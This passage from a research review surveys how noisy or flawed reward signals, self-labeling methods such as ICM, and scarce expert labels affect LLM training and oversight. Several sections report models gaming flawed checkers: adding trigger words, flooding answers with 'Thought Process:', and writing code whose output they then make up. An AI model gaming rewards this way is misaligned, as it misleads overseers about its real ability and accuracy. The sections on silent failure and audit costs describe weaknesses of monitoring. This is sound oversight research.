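This calculation is too pessimistic about many real answer keys, for two reasons. First, J reaches −1 only if the judge rewards every wrong answer, as a wrong key does when only two answers are possible. A wrong key to an open question accepts one wrong answer and rejects the rest. If a tenth of the model's wrong answers match the key, J is −0.1. If none do, J is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

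In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of wrong answer key on 800 mathematics problems. Their model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 24.8% on six tests before training. After training with 90% of the keys replaced by text the model was unlikely to produce, it averaged 36.2%. When the replacements were the model's own wrong answers, its average fell to 21.7%.

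The second reason is that learning carries over between questions. When Yang and colleagues made half of the answer keys wrong, the model's most common answer at first became correct more often on all questions, including the mislabeled ones, which fell behind only later. During this early period, the researchers replaced a key if the model gave one particular different answer more and more often. This raised the final average from 35.5% to 41.9% when the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes.

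Gupta and Joshi describe an even clearer case, in which researchers flipped the rewards for every answer to 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. J over all questions was still about 0.2, and the loss was much smaller than treating each question separately would predict. When the researchers flipped the rewards for half of the questions, which makes J zero, the model stopped learning.

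So the overall J can be a better guide when a judge's mistakes have nothing in common. If a judge is wrong on a random fifth of mathematics problems, the model has no simple rule to learn for when to calculate wrongly, and what it learns from the other problems counteracts the bad rewards. Outdated dosages share a rule, so a model that learned it could satisfy the second judge on every question.

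### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

A checker's mistakes can also depend on how the model writes its answer, so the model can change how often they happen. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic and controlled the checker's flaws. Moderate random errors only delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict.

Systematically rejecting right answers also did little more than delay learning, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo 3 found an easier solution and filled its answers with repeated English words, which confused the language detector.

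Consistently accepting wrong answers that fit a pattern was much more harmful. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The model could add "Certainly" to an otherwise normal solution, but the "python" checker led it to write code that it couldn't run and then make up the output.

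J doesn't predict this collapse. The "python" checker accepted every right answer, so its J could never fall below zero. But it rewarded every answer containing code and other answers only if they were correct, so the model moved toward code, where it was nearly always wrong. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage from such a flaw depends mainly on how often the model produces the feature that triggers the reward before training, and on whether answers containing that feature tend to be right.

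A checker that makes fewer errors at the start of training can even lead to worse results. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. Another accepted only those on one side, so it accepted fewer wrong answers at first. But the model trained with it did worse, probably because the checker steadily pushed its answers in one direction, away from the right one.

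Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Such flaws occur in practice, especially when the checker is a language model. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. This resembles the over-optimization of learned reward models and removes much of the advantage of having a checkable answer.

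### Whether any rate of error is safe

Zhu and Kang found no safe level of wrong labels, while Rahman and colleagues describe training as robust to moderate error. The studies differ in the kind of error, the model and the comparison.

| Study | Kind of error | Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers as keys | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct keys | 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong, 9.8 with 100% |
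| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most common wrong answer as the key | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Correct keys | Close in most settings with up to 30% wrong |
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong keys the model can or can't produce | Qwen3-4B | The model before training | 13.4 or 19.7 points higher with 10% wrong |
| Rad and colleagues | Random flips of individual rewards | Qwen2.5-3B | Correct rewards | 2.2 points lower at a J of 0.7 |

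Much of the disagreement between the first two studies is about what counts as a loss. Zhu and Kang treat a drop of 1.5 points as a measurable penalty, but on Rahman and colleagues' graphs it would look close to clean training. Yang and colleagues' model improved greatly with 10% wrong keys, but comparing it with its untrained state doesn't show how much more it would have gained from correct keys.

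The choice of baseline matters even more at high error rates. A model trained entirely on wrong answer keys can look successful when compared with the untrained model. Zhu and Kang also compared it with a model rewarded only for format, which showed that the answers in those keys contributed nothing useful. Rahman and colleagues did not make this comparison when they tested wrong keys, so some of the gains that Qwen kept when 70% of the answers were wrong may also have come from formatting.

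The choice of model limits how widely these results apply. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen, whose prior in mathematics is unusually strong. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, a rate that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated easily.

For a model with a strong prior, a few scattered errors therefore seem to do little harm, though rarely none. Errors that the model already tends to make, or can learn to trigger, can do much more harm at the same error rate. Developers can't rely on the training reward to tell these cases apart. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model's average reward was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, and only a test with correct answers showed that it had learned less.

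## Training without labels on the hard task

For some tasks, nobody can label the answers reliably. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even people with PhDs can be wrong 40% of the time on sufficiently specialized physics questions. To avoid collecting bad labels on such tasks, developers can label only easier cases and hope that what the model learns carries over to the hard ones, or they can have the model label the hard cases itself.

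### Labeling only the easy cases

Hase and colleagues gave a model labeled easy questions, labeled hard questions or no labeled questions, and tested each version on hard questions. On four datasets, the easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that the hard examples did. In one test, a model answered college questions almost as well with ten third-grade examples in its prompt as with ten college examples. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. Easy examples can work better than hard ones when the hard ones cost more to label or have more labeling mistakes.

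Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that checks answers may generalize to harder problems better than a model that writes them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems from the three easier levels of a five-level dataset. The reward model then scored solutions to the harder problems during reinforcement learning. The model trained this way could outperform models trained on correct answers at all five levels.

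A later test by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), was less encouraging. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six datasets from the results of more than 4,000 language models, divided each dataset into ten levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The gains were largest on neighboring levels and shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. When the gap was large, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse.

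The two studies partly disagree because they define "easy" differently. Kordi and colleagues measured what is hard for models, which had little to do with school grade and other human measures of difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly measured what is hard for people, which matters more when people write the labels. Questions that people find easy probably include some that models find hard, which may be why training on them carried over better to hard questions. Kordi and colleagues also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so there may have been less ability left to elicit.

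In the dosage example, doctors might label only the questions they feel sure about. If none of these involves a drug whose dose has changed, the labels can't distinguish the old guidelines from the current ones, just as labels on easy scenes couldn't distinguish the two reporters in the diamond vault. Doctors who confidently remember an outdated dose may also treat that question as easy and put the mistake back in the data.

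The 2026 paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers this approach for AI agents that do safety research, much of which is hard to evaluate. It points out that developers wouldn't need to evaluate the hard tasks if they could predict how training on easier ones carries over. Such predictions are still difficult. In Kordi and colleagues' tests on grade-school mathematics, training carried over moderately well in Qwen models but hardly at all in Llama models.

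### How a model can label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. For a dataset D in which example xᵢ has the label yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

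P(D) is called mutual predictability. To calculate it, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labeled examples, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives the hidden labels. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model recognizes. I(D) counts each pair of contradictory labels twice, once in each order. The weight α starts at 50.

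Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a program's tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and the same goes for claims 3 and 4. The table shows scores for four of the sixteen possible labelings, using probabilities invented for illustration.

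| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labeling in the top row is correct. The second row reverses every label, so its labels are just as consistent and also predict one another well. It scores lower only because the model has learned the usual meaning of "harmless". The third row favors honesty but also cheating, so the labels on one subject lead the model to mispredict the labels on the other.

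Calling everything true gets the best score, because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly during its search:

1. Give eight examples random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
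3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the changes if they raise U(D). If they lower it by an amount d, keep them with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Lower T, which controls how tolerant the search is, and return to step 2.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Keeping some of these changes early helps the search escape from a poor starting point, and returning to labeled examples lets it correct old mistakes. In one test, ICM's accuracy fell only moderately when all eight starting labels were wrong. The developer can then fine-tune a model on the finished labels or put them in a prompt.

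### How well self-labeling works

The table shows how accurate Llama models were on new questions when they learned from ICM's labels or from labels that people supplied.

| Task | Source of the other labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem right? (GSM8K) | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
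| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | One crowd worker per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The last task is the best evidence that self-labeling can bring out a skill that people lack, since human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The researchers could measure the model's accuracy because the bloggers had stated their own gender. In the Alpaca test, answers were judged against the majority vote of four people. ICM predicted that vote better than a model trained on individual workers' labels did, but the test can't show whether the majority was right.

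Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labeled 5,000 pairs of outputs, the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, and the assistant learned from the reward model. A second assistant learned from a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus graded both, so any bias in that model would have affected the comparison.

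In a separate test of the reward models, 5,000 ICM labels with Claude 4 Sonnet gave worse results than 5,000 human labels but better results than 512 human labels. Self-labeling is therefore most attractive when good human labels are scarce.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods can achieve most of these gains. They had a model label some examples, fixed contradictions among the labels, and used the results as examples for another round of labeling. Prompting with the resulting examples closed 83–100% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, which fits the earlier evidence that examples often just help a model recognize the task. These benchmarks are therefore a fairly easy test of self-labeling.

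Correct labels also gained an advantage when there was more data. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly 10 points with correct labels. The simple self-labeling methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale. They suggest, plausibly, that the difference arises because larger training runs teach a model new things as well as eliciting what it knows.

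### Where the supervision comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the explanation for these results is that the pretrained model's prior supplies the missing supervision. The theory covers learners with a few correct labels and many unlabeled questions. It selects the set of answers that maximizes

accuracy on the labels − √((−2 log₂ P + c) / 2N)

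where P is the prior probability of the whole set of answers, N is the number of labels and c is a constant that depends on how strong a guarantee the developer wants. With many labels, the penalty for improbable answers is small, so the labels largely decide the outcome. With few labels, the prior matters more. ICM uses a closely related measure and no correct labels at all, so it depends entirely on the prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that their method's worst-case guarantee is best when the prior is close to the process that generates the correct answers.

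In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested what happens when the prior is better for some groups than others. They used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions, then put the inferred answers in a prompt as examples. On new questions, the model predicted the most common answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers.

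They then randomly changed ICM's labels to make them less coherent while keeping their accuracy the same. The model's accuracy on new questions fell by about eight points. Coherent labels point clearly to one concept, and in this experiment that concept was close to the right one. This is compatible with the earlier finding that patterned errors do more harm than scattered ones, because coherent labels could also point clearly to a wrong concept.

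The method worked poorly for Nigeria, probably because the pretraining data contained too little about Nigerians' views. Mahbub and colleagues added four real survey answers to the questions where ICM was least confident, then reran the search. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when they added the same number of answers to randomly chosen questions. A few correct labels can greatly improve accuracy, but this way of choosing them relies on the model being unsure where it is wrong. If a model were confident about outdated dosages, the method would select questions about something else.

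### A preference the model can't guess

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun and built a dataset of poem pairs. In each pair, only one poem contained the word "sun", and that poem was always the preferred one. The task description asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The model can tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but nothing in its idea of a good poem, the task description or the unlabeled poems singles out that feature. Labels based on rhyme, imagery or length could be just as coherent. One sentence from the person would probably solve the problem, but that sentence would be a human judgment about what counts as good. ICM can only find concepts that are salient enough, meaning that the model readily picks them out when nobody has specified which one to use.

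### When another concept is more salient than truth

The poem experiment involved a preference that nobody could have guessed, but a model can also miss an ordinary concept, such as truth, when another is more salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with several methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods put the model's own labels in a prompt. Others used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained either without labels or on easy questions about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers didn't test ICM itself, but they included a form of self-labeling that needed less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

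In one experiment, the model had to choose the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence attributing one of the answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably the most salient of the three changes. It is also the most worrying, because the human text that models are trained on contains many passages in which experts' opinions settle a question.

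Another experiment used political statements that people had labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly tracked political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked whether it was toxic at least as closely as whether it was explicit. A clearly worded prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will find the right concept.

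A good method should have low confidence on questions that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgments as to the mathematics. They report in their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that one self-labeling method came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct.

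They hoped combining methods would help, since self-labeling might find several salient concepts and easy labels could then rule out the wrong ones. They also combined many probes, in case some of them tracked the truth. One such combination avoided tracking political leaning in the statements but didn't solve the problem with the comments, and no method was reliable across all the tests.

Easy labels alone did best on one realistic task, telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. A method's score was how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, with 0.5 as chance. A probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, while no other method exceeded 0.75, but the same kind of probe scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. All these experiments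 used Llama 3.1 models without fine-tuning or written reasoning, so current models may do better. But a more capable model may also know more about what experts and political groups believe, which could make those concepts more salient too.

### Silent failure

The researchers could detect these failures because they had correct labels for testing. A developer who uses self-labeling because no such labels exist lacks this check. Suppose ICM labels a set of medical answers according to the old dosage guidelines. The labels predict one another well and contain no contradictions. A reward model can learn them easily, and an assistant trained against it earns rising rewards. By every available measurement, the training appears to be working. Canavan and colleagues call this silent failure and warn that it may stay hidden until the method fails catastrophically. Their example is a system that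 looks for AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

Coherence can fall while accuracy rises. When Mahbub and colleagues added the four survey answers for Nigeria, the labels became less coherent but the model's predictions became much more accurate. Fast learning isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. The Claude assistant trained without human labels learned faster than its counterpart, but the earlier experiments with wrong answer keys also produced high rewards.

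Shrivastava and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to reproduce ICM's results with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. They found the peak only by comparing the labels with correct ones, so a developer without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop. Mahbub and colleagues, one of whom had helped develop ICM, later ran it successfully on several datasets, so such a collapse isn't inevitable.

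Testing the method on similar tasks with known answers can reduce the risk. Canavan and colleagues recommend including the difficulties expected in real use, since results on standard benchmarks are probably too optimistic. But someone has to anticipate those difficulties. For example, a test with misleading professors won't necessarily reveal a susceptibility to outdated guidelines.

### The human choices that remain

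People still make many decisions when a method uses no labels, starting with how to word the task. For the Claude assistant, the researchers asked which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". This wording replaced thousands of comparisons, but people still had to choose it and decide that it described a good assistant.

People also write the consistency rules. On Alpaca, ICM nearly always gave every claim the same label unless a rule prevented it. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule for TruthfulQA depended on the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. If the model recognized one answer as obviously false, the rule could therefore determine the labels of the others. This weakens one of ICM's most impressive results, because TruthfulQA tests whether a model can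 resist popular misconceptions.

The choice of data matters even when nobody labels it, as Lao (2026) argues about computer vision in *Position*. Photographers tend to center their subjects, and a web search for cups mostly returns pictures with the handle on the right. A model trained on such pictures learns from those choices without any labels. Language models likewise depend on what people have written and what developers have collected, as the results for Nigeria suggest. Developers also choose which examples a model will label, and the results can change greatly if nearly all of those examples are safe or correct.

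Finally, someone has to decide what the results mean. Some of Canavan and colleagues' probes separated statements into two groups without showing which group was true, so the researchers used correct labels to find out. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles that a model applies and checking that it interprets them as intended. Coherence can't replace that check, because a model that consistently reversed the meaning of "harmless" would also produce coherent labels.

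## Using the saved effort to make each judgment better

People still have to judge some outputs, and to the same standard, but they can spend more time on each one when a model learns from fewer labels. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 hours of doctors' time. If training takes 100,000 labels, each label gets six minutes, which is enough for a doctor to read two answers and pick the better one without looking anything up. If training takes 100 labels, each gets 100 hours. A doctor could then look up the current guidelines, read the studies behind them and ask a pharmacist to check the dose.

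### What the extra hours can buy

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that the main difficulty in overseeing AI is often the effort needed to review each action. Shlegeris is more concerned with an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people could understand given enough time, than with the AI usually discussed, whose actions nobody could understand. For example, when an AI fixes a bug in a large program, a reviewer has to decide whether the fix is good and whether it adds a security flaw. The reviewer may need to study the program, the AI's tests and the record of its work, which is possible for one fix but not for thousands.

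People's ability to detect a dangerous action depends on how much the developer spends examining it. Shlegeris expects the first AI systems that transform society to be not much smarter than people. If the project's whole budget went into examining one dangerous action by such a system, people would probably notice the danger, but they might well miss it if the developer spent only what it could afford to spend on every action. If larger models learn from fewer rewards, developers may do best to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each. Hilton likewise expected developers to scrutinize each datapoint if they needed only a few.

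The extra hours have to improve what the labeler knows. Collecting 1,000 six-minute votes on the same pair of answers would also take 100 hours, but it wouldn't correct a mistake the voters share, such as relying on the outdated dosage rule.

A small set of labels also covers fewer situations. A problem that affects 1% of cases will appear about 1,000 times in 100,000 randomly chosen cases, but has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 100. Careful labels also take longer. Even if 100 doctors work in parallel, each needs two and a half working weeks to produce a 100-hour label. Shlegeris points out that such delays make training less effective when it depends on fresh labels, and that AI agents may have to wait while people review their actions.

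### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Shlegeris called for research on the trade-off between the number of labels and their quality. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured it by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no questions about common sense and reading comprehension. The good labels were correct answers, and the cheap ones came from a much smaller model. Mallen and Belrose priced good labels at $1 each and cheap ones at 10 cents, then trained the model on the cheap labels before the good ones. The prices are invented, so only their ratio matters.

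| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

These results are averages over three tasks. On a set of five tasks, it was best to buy only cheap labels with up to $64, a mixture with $256 or $512, and only good labels with $1,024 or more. With very little money, the model learns more from ten cheap, unreliable labels than from one good label. Once it has learned most of what it can from cheap labels, the next dollar is better spent on good ones. At $257, it is best to spend about half the money on each kind. A developer who can afford enough good labels to finish training doesn't need the cheap ones.

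Larger models reached that point with fewer labels. On a broad multiple-choice exam, 256 or even 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's earlier training may have made the exam especially easy for GPT-4o mini. Still, it supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of more capable models should buy fewer and better labels.

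Good labels should go into fine-tuning rather than the prompt. Adding two labeled examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at the same budget, but it made little difference whether those examples were correct. The quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a lot. This agrees with earlier evidence that examples in a prompt often just help a model recognize the task.

The cheap labels in these experiments contained a small model's mistakes, which a stronger model can often filter out. Shared human mistakes could be harder to correct with a few good labels. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 cheap labels from raters who learned the outdated dosage rule and 100 good labels from doctors who checked the guidelines. If the old and current rules conflict in 5% of comparisons, about 50 cheap labels favor the old rule and about five good labels favor the current one, so a learner that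 weights all labels equally will learn the old rule.

Mallen and Belrose's method gives the good labels some advantage by using them last, but they didn't test it on errors of this kind. They also tested buying good labels for the questions the model was least certain about after the cheap stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference with $1,025 or more. This selection method probably wouldn't help with dosages, because 50 consistent labels would leave the model confident about the old rule.

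Later studies also found that a few good labels can be very useful. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model wrote programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labeling the three passages that a standard search method ranked highest changed agreement by at most 0.031. An example of each grade probably helped because the written guidelines left the boundaries between grades unclear.

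Labeling mistakes also do more harm in small sets. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that learns which cases to pass to which simulated expert. Fifty labels per expert closed most of the gap to the best achievable result, but only if those labels were high quality. The system assumes that an expert labels similar cases alike, so inconsistent mistakes in the initial set can spread to the labels the system generates.

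Developers who use cheap labels can also use accurate ones to filter them. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched people's choices in only 68% of about 156,000 comparisons, although some of those choices were presumably matters of taste. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter on correct labels that can select a much more accurate subset. Its success depends on the task, and the labels it kept were right 98% of the time on general knowledge but 69% of the time on difficult contest mathematics.

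A rater can also put more effort into each comparison by picking the best of several outputs before comparing it with another. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing from larger groups when human labels are scarce. If an AI judge makes labels cheap, choosing from smaller groups and collecting more comparisons is better.

### Teaching a reward model with an expert's critiques

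An expert who spends longer on an output can also explain what is good or bad about it. Ye and Benton used such explanations in a repeated process:

1. Train a language model against a reward model until over-optimization sets in.
2. Stop and have the expert grade new outputs, with a written critique and a score for each.
3. Use this feedback to update the reward model, then resume training.

Ye and Benton tried it on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety research project. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, stood in for the human experts. To find the best achievable result, they first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. This raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows how much of that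 gain the methods that need less expert grading achieved.

| How the reward model used expert feedback | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a rubric in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 1/50 of the gradings | About 35%, with 1/30 of the gradings |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer gradings | 100%, with 1/10 of the gradings |
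| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 1/3 of the gradings | 100% |

Rubrics helped with the stories, but mostly in the first round. For the research plans, they did no better than a reward model with no expert feedback. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance. Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch, because training on only a few gradings made the reward model agree less with the expert. The lightest version for stories began with 3,000 gradings. A human expert with 10,000 hours could spend just over three hours on each, compared with 100 hours in the opening example.

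When Ye and Benton trained a reward model for the stories on scores alone, over-optimization set in within 200 steps after every update. A reward model trained on the same number of gradings with both scores and critiques was much more robust, and critiques alone worked just as well. A score of 62 doesn't show whether the expert disliked the plot or the prose, so a reward model can match the score for the wrong reason.

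The savings might be smaller with real experts. People may score the same story less consistently than Opus 4.1, whose scores varied by about four or five points. Its judgments may also be easier for another language model to learn than a person's. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Since they defined success by the expert's score, their results don't show what happens when the expert is wrong.

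### Why checking stays expensive

In the rubric experiments, most of the expert's gradings were used to test the reward model rather than teach it. For the short stories, a model needed only ten graded examples to write a rubric, but choosing among 20 candidate rubrics took 800 gradings, and each check for over-optimization took 100 more. The whole run used about 3,000. Ye and Benton checked often because over-optimization was hard to reverse. They also found that they needed about 1,000 gradings to measure cleanly how well a reward model agreed with the expert.

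The uncertainty in a measured correlation is roughly one over the square root of the number of cases, or 0.10 for 100 gradings and 0.03 for 1,000. The candidate rubrics' correlations with the expert varied by about 0.1, so 100 gradings couldn't rank them reliably.

A more sample-efficient learner doesn't reduce the number of answers needed for an audit. It needs fewer training labels because its prior supplies the rest, but an audit can't rely on the prior it is meant to test. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that the medical model is wrong on fewer than 1% of questions. This takes about 300 randomly chosen answers with no mistakes, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass that test 5% of the time. If each answer takes 100 hours to judge, the audit takes 30,000 hours, three times the 10,000 hours budgeted for the 100 training labels. Showing that the error rate is below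 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers.

For some checks, collecting more labels can be better than making each one more reliable. *Don't Label Twice* examines how to use a fixed number of unreliable labels to find the more accurate of two classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories. It proves that labeling more cases once is better than labeling fewer cases several times and taking a majority vote. A factor from Angluin and Laird's work on random error, 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of labels that are wrong, gives a rough estimate of the difference. If 20% of labels are wrong, about 2.8 single labels provide as much information as one perfect label. A majority vote of three is wrong only 10.4% of the time, but matching one perfect label takes about 1.6 such votes, or 4.8 labels. This reasoning assumes that errors are random, not shared.

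AI judges could make audits cheaper if developers know how often the judges are wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, then uses them to correct its verdicts on a much larger set. In the simplest version,

model's accuracy = (share of answers the judge accepts − F) / (T − F)

where T is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong ones. If the judge accepts 76% of all answers, T is 90% and F is 20%, the model's accuracy is 80%. But the small set may contain only 20 wrong answers, of which the judge accepts four. The true F could then plausibly be 40%, which would make the model's accuracy 72%. *Noisy but Valid* therefore uses a statistical test that allows for this uncertainty and limits how often an unsafe model passes.

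Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. Cutting the 300-answer audit in half would still leave 15,000 hours of work. So far, researchers have reduced the effort of teaching models much faster than the effort of checking their answers.

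### Where money can buy a correct judgment

More expert time per label helps only with some kinds of output. If a machine can check the output, developers have little reason to pay an expert to judge it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof checker Lean verifies each step, so nobody has to judge the steps. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they intend, just as they have to check that an answer key is right.

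Money helps most when an expert can judge an output but needs a lot of time. Each year, US courts review millions of default judgments, which are rulings against people who didn't respond to a lawsuit. A reviewer may have to search many documents to check that a case meets every legal requirement. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave law students an AI assistant that cites the relevant documents. In a controlled study with 66 students, it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The gains were largest for requirements that involved extensive searching. Such tools let the same budget pay for more judgments or more careful ones.

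Some questions are too broad for any single expert. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) have narrow specialists identify a wrong option instead of the right one. A cardiologist may not know which of four diagnoses is correct but may be able to rule out the heart condition. If specialists rule out each wrong option equally often, a model with accuracy a will choose the ruled-out option in (1 − a)/3 of cases. A developer who sees this happen 10% of the time can infer that the model is right 70% of the time, without knowing the right answers. By this formula, the estimate takes about four times as many labels as an equally precise one based on correct answers.

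More time doesn't help if nobody can judge the output. Someone who studied the tampered footage from the diamond vault for 100 hours would still label the diamond safe. More time also doesn't help when every available expert shares the same mistake. Developers may not know when they are in this position, so training can fail without their noticing, as it can when a model labels its own data.

### Testing help for people who can't judge alone

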